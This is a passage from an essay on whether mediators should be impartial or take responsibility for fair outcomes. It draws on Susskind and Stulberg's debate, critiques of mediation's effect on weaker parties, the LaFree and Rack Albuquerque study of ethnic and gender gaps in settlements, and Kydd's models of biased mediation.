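McCrory argued that a court would have no fair way to judge such a case. It would have to decide whether the parties had found the best settlement, whereas judges reviewing a public agency ask only whether its decision was reasonable. It might also have to rely on hindsight, because nobody knows what precedent an agreement will set when it is made. McCrory added that the settlement belongs to the parties, whose liability Susskind never mentioned.

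These are strong reasons not to make mediators pay damages for unfair terms, but mediators may still bear some responsibility for them. Florida's disciplinary board reprimanded the mediator in the *Valchine* divorce without asking whether the couple had reached the best possible settlement. McCrory himself wanted a code of ethics for environmental mediators, and thought that a mediator should remind the parties of unrepresented interests at suitable moments. He also proposed that a public agency decide who may join the talks, so that the mediator would not seem to favour anyone by letting them in. That is a sensible answer to the problem Wirth ran into.

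### The argument thirty years on

In September 2011 Susskind and Stulberg debated the question again at Marquette University, in a discussion published as *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012). Bernie Mayer, a mediator on the panel, wrote in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* (2012) that neither man had changed his position much. Susskind wanted agreements that were fair, efficient, stable and wise. Stulberg saw mediation as a chance for people to take responsibility for their own problems, which required a mediator who was neutral about the result.

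Susskind and Stulberg used different terms for the mediator. Stulberg (2012) reports that Susskind avoided "neutral" and spoke of the "n+1", where n is the number of parties and the mediator is one more participant. Stulberg still wanted to distinguish the mediator's part in the talks from that of a bully or a philosopher king.

Susskind's position sounded milder in conversation. Mayer quotes him as saying that if the talks showed that an absent group would suffer, the mediator should suggest inviting it. This demands much less of a mediator than ensuring a fair result, and it is consistent with Stulberg's view that a mediator should raise awkward questions.

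Mayer thought both men had described the mediator's job wrongly. He argued that mediators cannot ensure a fair outcome, because they have neither the power nor the expertise, and that they cannot be fully neutral either. If one party negotiates better than the other, a mediator who makes sure both get to speak helps the weaker party, and one who stays passive helps the stronger. Mayer treated neutrality as an aspiration to be even-handed, and thought the debate had lasted because it was really about what kind of profession mediation is.

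He is right that everything a mediator does affects the parties, but a mediator can affect a result without aiming at it, just as a referee who enforces the rules may help the faster team without wanting it to win. His claim that mediators lack power over outcomes also fits disputes over dams better than disputes over rent. One sentence from the mediator about how judges treat unheated apartments could be worth $3,500 to the tenant.

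Mayer also describes how mediators who like one side more than the other can try so hard to be fair to the side they like less that they let down the side they sympathise with. A mediator who feels sorry for the tenant may keep quiet about the boiler for this reason, believing that staying silent shows discipline.

More recent writers have questioned whether neutrality is still a good name for the ideal. *Neutrality in 2020* calls Stulberg's article foundational but doubts that mediators today understand the commitment as he meant it. Pauli (2022), in *The “End” of Neutrality*, finds neutrality unsatisfying in tumultuous times, when the norms around a mediator are shifting, and proposes starting from human dignity, the inherent worth of every person. Dignity alone doesn't settle the tenant's case, because it could justify either respecting her decision to sign or stopping her from signing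 uninformed.

### Three positions

These arguments leave a mediator with three positions. A process-only mediator answers for how the parties reached their agreement and leaves the terms to them. Stulberg and McCrory are close to this position, as are the 2005 *Model Standards*. A mediator with a minimum also leaves the terms to the parties, but will not help with an agreement that falls below that minimum. The family standards set a minimum by letting a mediator withdraw over unconscionable terms, and Susskind described one when he said that mediators should probably withdraw from unjust agreements. A fair-terms mediator accepts responsibility for the substance of every agreement, as Susskind did when he wrote about ensuring fairness.

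Three versions of the tenant's case can test them. In the first, the original, she does not know about her defence. In the second, she knows about it and signs an agreement to pay $6,000 anyway. In the third, the landlord accepts $2,500, and in exchange she stops asking him to repair a leaking pipe that is ruining the ceiling of the apartment below.

| Mediator | Tenant does not know of her defence | Tenant knows and signs anyway | Terms harm the neighbour |
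|---|---|---|---|
| Process-only | Checks that she understands the agreement and suggests advice; lets her sign if she still wants to | Lets her sign | Asks whether the neighbour might cause trouble; lets them sign |
| With a minimum | Withdraws if the minimum covers ignorance; stays if it covers only extreme terms | Stays unless the terms alone are too extreme | Withdraws if the harm is serious |
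| Fair-terms | Will not help with $6,000 and works towards a lower figure | Asks why, and may still refuse | Wants the neighbour heard or the terms changed |

### When the tenant does not know

A fair-terms mediator needs a figure to aim at. Suppose she thinks the tenant has an 80 per cent chance of persuading a judge about the boiler. On average, the tenant would then owe 0.8 × $2,500 + 0.2 × $6,000, or $3,200. If a trial would also cost each side $500 in time and worry, the tenant gains from any settlement below $3,700 and the landlord from any above $2,700, so a reasonable figure lies between the two. But if the mediator puts the chance at 50 per cent, the average is $4,250 and the range becomes $3,750 to $4,750, which does not overlap with the first.

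The mediator's estimate will depend on facts she may not have. A judge may want to know whether the tenant reported the fault or turned a repairman away, and how long the heating was off. Without those answers, the mediator is in a poor position to say that $3,200 is fair and $4,200 is not.

The mediator can say much more confidently that $6,000 is a mistake. On the same assumptions, paying the full sum makes sense for the tenant only if her chance of winning is below about one in seven. A mediator can be very unsure of the right figure and still be confident that $6,000 is wrong. This is a good reason to prefer a minimum standard to making mediators fully responsible for fair terms.

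But withdrawal does little for the tenant. If the mediator leaves without saying why, the tenant still does not know about her defence. She may still sign, or the landlord may sue, and if she never mentions the boiler she may lose the full $6,000 and have to pay his court costs. If the mediator explains that she is leaving because one of them may not know the legal position, that warning helps the tenant, but the mediator could have given it without leaving. If the mediator threatens to leave unless the landlord lowers his figure, she is acting as a fair-terms mediator and using withdrawal to pressure him.

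Process-only mediators have to decide whether the parties' knowledge is part of the process. If it is not, equal speaking time and a polite tone are enough, and the tenant signs. If it is, as the *Model Standards* imply by saying that self-determination requires informed choice, the mediator has to make sure the parties are informed before anyone signs. She could start with the kind of questions Stulberg wanted the employer and the union to face, such as asking the tenant whether paying in full is in her interest and what she thinks a judge would say. A tenant who has never heard of the defence may answer that she owes the money. The mediator would then have to explain the law to both parties, as Waldman's norm-educating mediator would.

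This may cost the landlord up to $3,500, but he has no right to benefit from the tenant's ignorance, and he can still argue that his case is stronger than she now thinks.

### When she knows and signs anyway

The figures are the same in this version, but the case for stopping the agreement is much weaker. The tenant may want the landlord to renew her lease, need a good reference for her next apartment, or think she behaved badly when she stopped paying without saying anything. Only she can judge how much these things are worth to her. So most of what was wrong in the original case came from what the tenant did not know, and a mediator can correct that without judging the terms.

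This case is difficult for fair-terms mediators. If they count the tenant's reasons, they accept her judgment of what the deal is worth and become process-only mediators who ask careful questions. If they disregard those reasons, they are telling an informed adult that she may not spend $3,500 to keep her home.

The tenant may instead be afraid that the landlord will evict her or make her life miserable if she mentions the boiler. A process-only mediator should care about this too, because the tenant's choice is then informed but not free. The mediator might find out by asking her in caucus what she thinks would happen if she offered less. A minimum based only on the terms would miss the problem, since the tenant pays $6,000 whether she is grateful or afraid.

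### When the neighbour pays

The landlord and the tenant both benefit from the last version. She saves $3,500, he avoids a trial and a plumber's bill, and both know exactly what they are agreeing to. But their agreement leaves the downstairs neighbour, who knows nothing about it, with a ruined ceiling.

Informed choice does not justify this agreement, because the neighbour did not choose it. A process-only mediator can still ask what happens when the neighbour complains, and point out that a private agreement between two people does not take away a third person's right to sue. That may be enough to get the pipe mended, but only if the neighbour is likely to make trouble. If he is old, ill or afraid of the landlord himself, the parties may expect him to put up with it, and a mediator who cares only about whether the agreement will last has no further point to raise.

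Susskind's argument is strongest here, and Stulberg's reply about absent parties has little force. The mediator may not know who the neighbour is, but she can be sure he doesn't want water coming through his ceiling. She can propose that the landlord repair the pipe as part of the deal, or that they ask the neighbour to join the mediation. If they refuse and the damage is serious, she has a better reason to withdraw than in either of the other versions, because the person who will suffer never had the chance to say no. Whether she may also warn him depends on the confidentiality rules where she works, which may well forbid it.

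## How can a weaker party be protected if the mediator must stay impartial?

The tenant without heating has other disadvantages besides not knowing the law. Her landlord can wait months for a court date, while she is afraid of losing her home. A mediator who gives them equal time and asks them the same questions does not change this. Since the 1980s, critics have argued that treating unequal people alike favours whoever was already stronger.

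### The case against treating unequal parties alike

*Against Settlement*, by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss (1984), argued that settlements in general can disadvantage the poorer party. People settle a lawsuit according to what they expect from a trial and what they can afford. A poor party may lack the information to predict how a trial would go, may need money at once, for hospital bills, for example, and so accept less than a court would award later, or may be unable to pay for a trial. Fiss accepted that wealth also matters in court, but thought a judge could reduce its effect, for example by asking a question that a badly represented party had failed to ask. He also thought courts exist to enforce public values, so a settlement could end a dispute without doing justice.

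William Magavern's *Environmental Mediation: How Valid an Alternative?* (1988) applied this to disputes over pollution and development. He argued that informal talks deprive weak parties of the protection of formal procedure, even though that protection is often inadequate. But he noted that time pressure favours the side that can wait longer, which is sometimes the poorer one. Citizens' groups often win concessions from a developer by threatening to delay a project. At Love Canal, a toxic waste site in New York State, delay instead hurt the residents, who needed a clean-up and compensation.

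The best-known critique is Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), about women in compulsory divorce mediation. California required parents who disagreed about custody to try mediation before a judge would hear the case. Grillo argued that this could deprive a woman of the chance to have a judge confirm her account of the marriage. She also thought a mediator's disapproval was subtle but powerful, because divorcing parents badly want others to see them as good parents, and a mother who held out might come to feel selfish. In private sessions, bias about race or gender might go unnoticed, and some women would find it intolerable even to bargain with the man they were leaving.

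Suppose a mediator tells both parents to forget the past and concentrate on next year's schedule. The instruction is the same for both, but it does far more damage to the case of a mother who argues that she did nearly all the childcare for eight years. Frenkel (2021), in *The Grillo Effect at Thirty*, notes that writers before Grillo had raised concerns about women, poor people and minorities in mediation. Grillo's article appeared as family courts across the country were adopting informal procedures.

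In *Practice and Paradox* (1991), based on mediation sessions they had studied, Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin argued that whoever speaks first tends to define what the dispute is about and who is at fault. The second speaker then denies, excuses or justifies, and so accepts the first speaker's account of what the dispute is about. If the landlord opens with two months of unpaid rent, the tenant will probably explain why she hasn't paid, and the broken boiler becomes her excuse instead of his breach. This can happen even if each has ten minutes to speak. Cobb and Rifkin thought mediators who took neutrality to mean staying out of the story were helping the first speaker without noticing it.

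A mediator can correct this without taking a side. Burns did so in the rent dispute when he stopped Maureen's cross-examination and asked Julie how she saw the situation. A mediator can also hear both parties privately first, or let the second speaker choose which subject to discuss next.

### The defenders' replies

Rosenberg's *In Defense of Mediation* (1991) was a reply to Grillo, his colleague at the University of San Francisco, who had introduced him to mediation. He accused her of judging mediation by its worst practitioners, which he compared to describing medicine through stories of doctors who rape their patients.

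Most of her stories, he added, came from a hybrid procedure. California let counties adopt rules under which the mediator, if the talks failed, recommended a custody arrangement to the judge. Rosenberg thought parents might be guarded under such rules, and that the mediator might lose patience because she could get the result she wanted another way. He defended only mediation in which the mediator has no such power. This is a good reason to separate mediating from recommending, but it answers only part of the critique. A mediator who reports to nobody can still make a mother feel selfish, or let the father define the problem.

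Rosenberg also complained that Grillo faulted mediators whatever they did. She criticized them for correcting an imbalance of power and for leaving it alone, and for raising the question of fairness and for avoiding it. He had a point, since a critique that rejects every possible response gives a mediator no guidance. But every response may do some harm, and a mediator may have to choose the least harmful one.

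His evidence came mostly from surveys. Parents who went through compulsory custody mediation were about twice as likely to be satisfied with the process and the result as parents who went to court without it, and they complied with their agreements more often. The average case took 2.5 sessions and a little over three hours. In one Californian study, even among women who had used the hybrid procedure, the great majority said that it let them express their views and made them more confident in standing up for themselves. This is evidence against Grillo's view that the process silences women, although parents can be satisfied with an agreement without knowing what they gave up.

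Rosenberg also asserted that bias against women, people of colour and the poor is more likely in a courtroom than in mediation, and that it is less likely to affect the outcome when it occurs in mediation. To test this, researchers would need to compare what different groups receive in each setting.

### Small claims in Albuquerque

Gary LaFree and Christine Rack (1996), in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, compared what minority disputants received in court and in mediation, after finding no published study that had done so. Richard Delgado and colleagues had argued in 1985 that formal rules and courtroom norms restrain people from acting on prejudice. But Neil Vidmar, who studied small claims, had thought the choice between court and mediation made little difference once researchers allowed for how much of the debt the defendant had admitted owing.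 In his data, tenants and consumers did as well as anyone else in both settings.

LaFree and Rack studied cases filed between September 1990 and August 1991 in the Metropolitan Court of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which heard claims of up to $5,000. They used the categories "Anglo", meaning non-Hispanic white, and "minority", which there mostly meant Hispanic. They left out evictions, which rarely went to mediation and were governed by separate law.

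For each case they divided the amount awarded or agreed by the amount claimed, so a claimant who asked for $1,000 and got $600 scored 0.60. They analysed 306 court judgments and 153 mediated settlements, with these average results for claimants:

| Claimant | Share of claim received in court | Share received in mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 0.735 | 0.712 |
| Anglo women | 0.601 | 0.689 |
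| Minority women | 0.653 | 0.458 |
| Minority men | 0.553 | 0.398 |

These averages mix different kinds of cases. A business collecting an unpaid bill usually recovers most of it, and Anglo men were more likely to bring such claims and to have a lawyer. LaFree and Rack therefore controlled for nine features of the case, including the size of the claim, whether the other side had filed a counterclaim, and who had a lawyer. In court, the differences between ethnic and gender groups were then smaller, and none was statistically significant. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 cents less per dollar claimed than Anglo men. Minority women received about 15 cents less, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

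The results for Anglo women do not fit Grillo's warning. In mediation, these women did about as well as Anglo men when bringing claims and somewhat better when defending against them. LaFree and Rack cautioned that divorce and custody cases might be different. They also found that some of these women were lawyers collecting debts who preferred mediation. One said she let people tell her how much they could afford because "I find you get more that way." Courts there did not routinely turn mediated settlements into court orders, so a collector who accepted a smaller sum might have improved the chance of being paid.

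Frequent users of the court had an advantage in both settings, but a smaller one in mediation. With the other features held constant, a claimant's lawyer was worth about 28 cents per dollar claimed in court and about 4 cents in mediation, and the 4-cent effect could easily be due to chance. These results go against the view that informal procedures mainly help people who are used to litigation.

### Who was mediating

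The cases usually had two mediators. The gap between Anglo and minority claimants depended on who they were:

| Mediators | Anglo claimants' share | Minority claimants' share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anglo | 0.715 | 0.374 | 0.341 |
| One Anglo, one minority | 0.759 | 0.406 | 0.353 |
| Two minority | 0.607 | 0.495 | 0.112 |

With two minority mediators, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. About half of the narrowing came from minority claimants receiving more, and half from Anglo claimants receiving less. The figures do not show whether respondents had been paying Anglo claimants too much when an Anglo mediator was present, paying minority claimants too little, or both.

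The 129 volunteer mediators had at least 40 hours' training and were told to concentrate on the process and not to give opinions about settlements or likely court results. They were supposed to be process-only mediators in the previous section's sense. Whatever caused the gap, these instructions did not prevent it.

LaFree and Rack thought three things contributed, one being that defendants conceded less to minority claimants from the start. In one case, a minority woman was suing an Anglo man over repairs to a trailer and its title papers. He opened by saying, "I won't pay any money," and she eventually dropped her claim.

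Anglo mediators also seemed to treat Anglo claimants' demands for money as fixed but minority claimants' demands as negotiable. In one vandalism case, a Hispanic man had witnesses and his Anglo neighbours had admitted most of the damage, but the two mediators, both Anglo women, described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and began helping the neighbours work out what they wanted. Minority claimants dropped their claims in 16.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.7 per cent for Anglo claimants.

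The last explanation, which doesn't involve unfair treatment, is that some minority claimants cared less about money or more about the relationship. Minority claimants accepted non-monetary outcomes, such as a repair or the return of property, about twice as often as Anglo claimants. In one case, an Anglo businessman had damaged a Hispanic jeweller's belt buckle, and she settled without payment. She told the researchers that she wasn't happy with the outcome and had not felt comfortable confronting him, but also that she was "very satisfied". She may have freely chosen to keep the peace, or she may have felt pressure and learned to live with it, and a measure of satisfaction doesn't show which.

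In six cases where two women mediated a minority woman's claim, the claimant received on average 6 cents per dollar claimed, compared with 67 cents in the other cases that two women mediated. LaFree and Rack suggested that women mediators were more likely to press for some resolution when a defendant refused to pay and the claimant was open to other terms. Six cases are far too few to support a general claim about women mediators.

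### What the figures cannot show

The researchers randomly selected newly contested claims for mediation, but the parties could refuse, and many who took part did not settle. The court sample included 78 cases that had already gone through mediation without agreement. People who settled may have differed from people who went to trial in ways that the nine controls missed. The averages also exclude settlements whose main terms were not about money.

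The ratio of award to claim doesn't measure how strong the claim was, so a claimant who asks for twice what he can prove will score badly even if everyone treats him fairly. The samples are also small once the cases are split by mediator, with 14 to 18 minority claimants in each row. LaFree and Rack cautioned that Hispanic people in New Mexico, many of whose families have lived there since colonial times, may fare differently in mediation from Cuban Americans in Miami or Puerto Ricans in New York. They asked other researchers to repeat the work elsewhere.

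*Minorities, Mediation, and Method* (2008) summarises law students' reports from more than 125 cases involving minority parties or mediators. Such reports can show how a misunderstanding arose, but not what the same parties would have received from a judge or another mediator.

The Albuquerque study is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that mediation is generally biased. Its most useful finding for mediators is that sessions can be even-handed in form and still produce different results for different groups. A mediator is unlikely to notice this herself, because a pattern across 150 cases can't be seen in any one of them. A mediation programme can look for it by recording who received what.

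LaFree and Rack also thought the field had to decide what mediation was for. If it is meant to reproduce what a court would do, mediators should tell the parties the likely result in court. If it is an alternative to court, mediators should explain the difference to them.

### Lawyers, for both sides or one

Another response to inequality is to have someone other than the mediator, most obviously a lawyer, protect the weaker party. If both parties have lawyers, the mediator can leave each lawyer to find out what the client is giving up. This is why courts are unsympathetic to represented parties who later complain about a mediator.

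An imbalance between the parties grows when only one of them has a lawyer. Under the AFCC family standards, a mediator should include a lawyer whom either party wants present, unless the law excludes lawyers. If only the husband has a lawyer, the mediator therefore can't restore balance by sending that lawyer out of the room, but she can postpone the session while the wife looks for one.

A cheaper arrangement is for the parties to negotiate alone and then each pay a lawyer to read the draft. This works well for errors that appear on the page, such as a missing deadline for transferring a house. It works less well for the tenant, because a lawyer who reads "tenant shall pay $6,000 by Friday" will see an ordinary debt, and will learn about the boiler only if he asks why she stopped paying or she mentions it. Giving the lawyers a short list of the main facts, approved by both parties, would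 make this review much more reliable.

### Someone to speak for the child

When parents divorce, a court can appoint a representative for their child. Under the AFCC standards, the mediator must tell the representative about the mediation and, as local law requires or with both parents' consent, share any agreements about the child. The representative may attend. The mediator should also explain to the parents that the child's views are one factor in the parenting plan and do not decide it.

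If someone else represents absent people, the mediator no longer has to speak for them, which answers Stulberg's objection that she cannot. But the neighbour with the ruined ceiling has no representative, and neither did Denver's future water customers.

### Approval by a judge

Some agreements, especially those about children, take effect only when a judge approves them, and the family standards require the mediator to tell the parties this at the start. A judge can refuse terms that are clearly bad from the agreement itself, such as a plan that leaves a young child without support.

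But a judge usually sees a signed document from two people who both want it approved. He has not heard witnesses, and if the husband has left a pension off the list of assets, the document may look reasonable. Court approval therefore protects a party better from extreme terms than from not knowing the facts. Fiss worried that a judge asked to modify a settlement years later would likewise have no trial record to work from.

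### Time to think

A pause before signing is a small burden and does not require the mediator to judge the terms. It helps most when a party is tired or under pressure, as the wife in the *Valchine* divorce said she was. It also gives a party time to consult a friend or a lawyer.

Delay hurts someone who needs money or a home immediately, and Fiss worried about people in this position. An unemployed man waiting for his last month's wages may prefer to sign tonight. He would be better off receiving the undisputed part now and leaving the rest open for a few days.

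### Minnesota's warning

Minnesota's Civil Mediation Act uses warnings as a safeguard. A mediated settlement binds the parties only if it says that it is binding and records that they received certain warnings in writing, or if they were otherwise told of these conditions. The warnings are that the mediator has no duty to protect their interests or inform them of their legal rights, that signing may adversely affect those rights, and that they should consult a lawyer before signing if they are unsure of their rights.

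The Minnesota wording is more candid than most of what parties hear about impartiality. A party who hears that "the mediator is neutral" may think somebody will keep things fair. The Minnesota wording makes clear that nobody in the room has that job unless she brings someone.

Its weakness is that the last warning is only for people who are unsure of their rights. The tenant believes that people who rent apartments owe rent, and she is sure that she owes all of it, so she won't think the warning applies to her. A warning that named the subject, for example by saying that a tenant may owe less if the apartment had serious defects, would be much more likely to get her attention, but somebody would have to write a version for each common type of dispute.

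The rule can also help people who need no protection. In *Haghighi v. Russian-American Broadcasting* (1998), the parties' lawyers handwrote a settlement at the end of a mediation, and the parties signed every page. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the settlement unenforceable because it did not say that it was binding, although nobody in the case had misunderstood the mediator's role. Such a strict formality is most useful to a party who regrets a deal and has a lawyer who knows the statute. It does not help a tenant who never hears of the statute and so keeps paying.

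The Act gives debtors further protection. An agreement between a debtor and a creditor becomes binding only 72 hours after they sign it, and either may withdraw before then. Because both have this right, the mediator can mention it without favouring either, though in practice it will mostly help debtors. The Act also directs courts to set aside or reform a settlement if a mediator's evident partiality or misconduct prejudiced a party's rights. Unlike the *Valchine* exception in Florida, this rule applies whether or not a court ordered the mediation.

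### Two kinds of ombuds

Organisations that employ people to handle complaints have had to choose between a neutral official and a protector, and some have created a separate office for each. An ombuds is an official who receives complaints or concerns about an organisation and tries to get them resolved. The American Bar Association's standards for ombuds offices, revised in 2004, distinguish several types.

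An organisational ombuds works inside a company, university or agency and helps people with problems there, informally and in confidence. If a laboratory technician says that her supervisor is taking credit for her work, the ombuds can listen, explain which procedures exist, carry a message or bring the two of them together, but does not take her side. Under the International Ombudsman Association's professional standards, an ombuds should advocate for fair processes but not for any individual.

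An advocate ombuds has a duty to a particular group, usually a vulnerable one. In the United States, for example, long-term care ombuds work for nursing home residents. If a resident says that staff leave her in bed all day, the bar association's standards expect the ombuds to evaluate the complaint objectively first. The ombuds may conclude that she is mistaken, but if the complaint is justified, the ombuds takes the resident's side and presses the home to fix the problem.

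The technician and the nursing home resident can both find out in advance what kind of help they are getting. An organisational ombuds has to stay neutral to keep the supervisor's trust, whereas a nursing home ombuds is supposed to advocate for the resident. Mediation has no equivalent of the nursing home ombuds. A programme that wanted to offer the same protection could employ an adviser for unrepresented parties who works outside the mediation and has no duty to the other side. The mediator could then refer both parties to advisers and stay neutral.

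### When there is nobody else

Many people in small disputes have no lawyer, no adviser close by, and no judge who will read the agreement. Even when neither party has a lawyer, the parties may be very unequal. A landlord with forty apartments has probably been to court over rent many times, unlike a tenant in her first apartment.

The AFCC family standards define impartiality as including a commitment to help all the participants rather than any one of them. Under that definition, a mediator who reads the agreement aloud to a man who struggles with print is being impartial, provided she would do the same for the other side. The 2005 *Model Standards* put more weight on avoiding the appearance of partiality, so they give a mediator outside family disputes less support for this kind of help, but they don't require her to pretend that the parties are equally prepared.

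The mediator can do a lot to protect the weaker party with measures that apply to both. She can meet each party alone before the joint session and ask what they know about their position, so that whoever speaks first doesn't decide what gets discussed. She can give both the same written page on the law of unheated apartments and the phone number of a free legal clinic, and adjourn until they have had time to call. She can suggest letting either party cancel the agreement by noon on Wednesday. The landlord loses some certainty, but he gets the same right, and if he refuses, the tenant learns that he does not want her to seek advice.

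The tenant may still not call the clinic. If she is about to sign without calling, the mediator has to decide whether to explain the defence herself, which the rules in most places let her do in general terms. LaFree and Rack also advise mediators to recognise their own power to bring people to agreement, and to forgo it when the negotiation is lopsided. In Albuquerque, all ten disputes with a minority woman as claimant and two women as mediators ended in agreement, nine during the session and one immediately afterwards. Some of those claimants might have done better if a mediator had been willing to send them back to court.

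## Does a mediator have to be impartial to be effective?

Professional rules require impartiality because favouritism is unfair to the other party. Many mediators also believe, as Stulberg did, that neutrals get better results because people confide in them. Political scientists who study wars have doubted this for decades, because the mediators in wars are often governments with allies and interests of their own. Some argue that a mediator who leans to one side can do things that a neutral can't.

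*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) compares two attempts to persuade a government to give way. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did. In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest terms.

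Kydd explains the difference by what each mediator wanted. Haig admitted that he sympathised with the British, and a friend of Britain would say Britain was ready to fight whether or not it was true. Russia was Serbia's friend, so it had no reason to frighten Milosevic into a concession he could have avoided. Two cases prove little, and Kydd cites another scholar who thinks Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then and that the invasion threat was unimportant. Kydd also argues that Galtieri would have had good reason to doubt a mediator who favoured nobody and simply wanted peace.

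### Why a party may doubt someone who only wants a deal

Kydd calls a mediator biased if she prefers the terms that one party prefers, and unbiased if she doesn't care what the terms are. His unbiased mediator still cares whether the parties reach an agreement, because a conflict would leave her worse off.

His model covers only one task, telling one party how far the other is prepared to go. The other party can't do this convincingly itself, because a side that would back down has as much reason to say "we'll fight" as one that would fight. It has the same reason to bluff to the mediator, so she needs other sources, such as her own research, people who know the parties or, if she represents a government, its spies. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk". Making the statement has no direct consequences for the speaker, so a listener should believe it only if the speaker has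 no reason to lie.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows the problem. Companies A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and A makes a single offer. B will accept 0.2 if it is weak (a fight would cost it a lot) but needs 0.5 if it is strong. A thinks there is a 0.4 chance that B is strong, and A will end up with 0.3 if B refuses.

If A offers 0.5, B always accepts and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak and gets 0.3 when B is strong, which averages 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. So A offers 0.2, and the talks fail 40 per cent of the time.

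If a mediator joins the talks and forms her own view of B, and that view is right 90 per cent of the time, she will conclude that B is weak in 58 of 100 such disputes and be wrong about four of them. The chance that B is strong is therefore 4/58, or about 0.07, when she concludes "weak", and 36/42, or about 0.86, when she concludes "strong". If she reports honestly and A believes her, A offers 0.2 when she says "weak" and 0.5 when she says "strong", and the talks fail only 4 per cent of the time.

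But suppose the mediator only wants an agreement. When she thinks B is weak, an honest report leads A to offer 0.2, which carries a 7 per cent risk of failure. If she says B is strong, A offers 0.5 and B is certain to accept. She will therefore always say B is strong, and if A realises this, it will ignore her and offer 0.2, as it would have done without her.

| Mediator | A's offer | How often talks fail | A's average result |
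|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Honest, and A believes her | 0.2 or 0.5, depending on her report | 4% | 0.65 |
| Wants only agreement, and A knows it | 0.2 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Wants only agreement, and A believes her | 0.5 | Never | 0.50 |

Kydd assumes that A understands the mediator's motives, so the trusting A in the bottom row is not part of his model. This A does worse than it would with no mediator, although the mediator settles every dispute.

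### How much bias is enough

Suppose the mediator also cares how well A does. Let *b* be the weight she gives to A's result and *L* her loss if the talks fail. When she thinks B is weak, telling the truth raises A's average result from 0.50 to about 0.77, but gives her a 7 per cent risk of losing *L*. She will tell the truth if 0.27 × *b* is greater than 0.07 × *L*, that is, if *b*/*L* is greater than about 0.26. When she thinks B is strong, she has no reason to lie, since a higher offer is better for A and more likely to succeed.

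So she needs only a mild preference for A. But the less reliable her reading is, the more she must favour A, because honestly reporting "weak" becomes riskier. If she were right 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, *b*/*L* would have to exceed about 0.63.

Kydd also found an upper limit on useful bias, because a mediator can want A to win so badly that she becomes "more royalist than the king". Suppose A's 0.3 is an even chance of winning the whole prize, worth 0.5, minus 0.2 in costs, and the mediator cares about the prize but not about A's costs. Once *b* is more than 20 times *L*, she will tell A that B is weak even when she thinks B is strong, pushing A into a fight it would rather avoid.

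In this example, B has no reason to reject a mediator who is A's friend. Without her, A offers 0.2 whether B is strong or weak. With her, a strong B usually gets 0.5, and a weak B occasionally does by mistake. B would have a reason to reject her if A had started out thinking that B was more than 60 per cent likely to be strong. A would then have offered 0.5 anyway, and a mediator who revealed B's weakness would leave B 0.3 worse off. *Biased Mediation*, a more recent theoretical paper, likewise finds that when the parties are hiding a lot from each other, they will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great, and that she can then be as effective as an unbiased one.

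A biased mediator can help by getting concessions from the side she favours. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the challenging state did worse when it was allied to the mediator. Kydd concedes that many of those mediators were great powers, which may have swayed their allies with rewards and threats rather than information.

Kydd adds that useful mediators are rare, because someone who favours one side seldom knows the other well. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge correctly that Britain would fight, but it was also why the Argentines didn't believe him.

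### Honesty without taking sides

The mediators in these models lie whenever they gain by it. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, explicitly assumes they have "no intrinsic commitment to honesty". Real mediators may have such a commitment, and even a weak one can be enough to keep them honest. In the example, telling the truth about a weak B leaves the mediator worse off by only 7 per cent of *L* on average. A mediator who minds lying more than that will report honestly without favouring either party.

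A also has to believe that the mediator is honest. Professional duties, such as the ban on false "best offer" statements, give A some reason to believe this, especially if mediators who break them are punished.

In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) studied a different task, in which a mediator vouches for each side to the other because both would gain from a deal but each fears that the other will cheat. For example, rebels may have to hand over their weapons before the government shares power. Reputation may keep a mediator honest if she does this repeatedly. If she will do it only once, the two sides can believe her only if she would rather see no deal than see either side cheated. A partisan would vouch for her friend whatever she knew, and a mediator who only wanted agreement would vouch for everyone. So bias, which helps a mediator deliver a warning, prevents her from vouching credibly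 in this case.

But a mediator can be believed even if she is slightly biased or indifferent to the terms, provided she wants more work and will lose it when someone she has vouched for cheats. Kydd's examples include the private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing so that a trader could ask about a stranger before dealing with him. By contrast, President Clinton stood to gain enormously from a settlement between Israel and the Palestinians at Camp David in 2000, and was unlikely to mediate anything as important again.

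Reputation deters mediators from giving false assurances more than from giving false warnings. If a mediator vouches for a party who then cheats, the victim finds out. If she tells A that B is strong when she thinks it is weak, A offers 0.5, B accepts, and A never learns that 0.2 would have been enough. A could discover the lie only by noticing a pattern across many disputes. An insurance company that used the same mediator in fifty disputes like this one would be told all fifty times to raise its offer, while an honest mediator would say so about 21 times. A tenant who meets the mediator only once can't notice such a pattern.

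Private mediators also have to keep confidences. If B admits in caucus that it would accept 0.2, the mediator may not tell A. But if she warns A whenever she thinks B is strong, her silence in other cases will suggest that B is weak. Stulberg's mediator, who may tell a party that the other side will not accept a demand, has the same problem if she says so only when it is true. A mediator who wants to be both truthful and discreet may have to refuse, in every case, to say how far the other side will go.

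### What researchers have found in wars

Theorists disagree about bias partly because they define it differently. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, concluded from a model and a statistical analysis that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. But as Kydd explains, Rauchhaus counted a mediator as neutral if her preferred outcome lay between the two settlements on offer. A mediator who wanted two countries to share a disputed island would be neutral by that definition, even though she has a firm view about the terms. Kydd and Rauchhaus agree that the parties will not believe a mediator who cares only about avoiding war.

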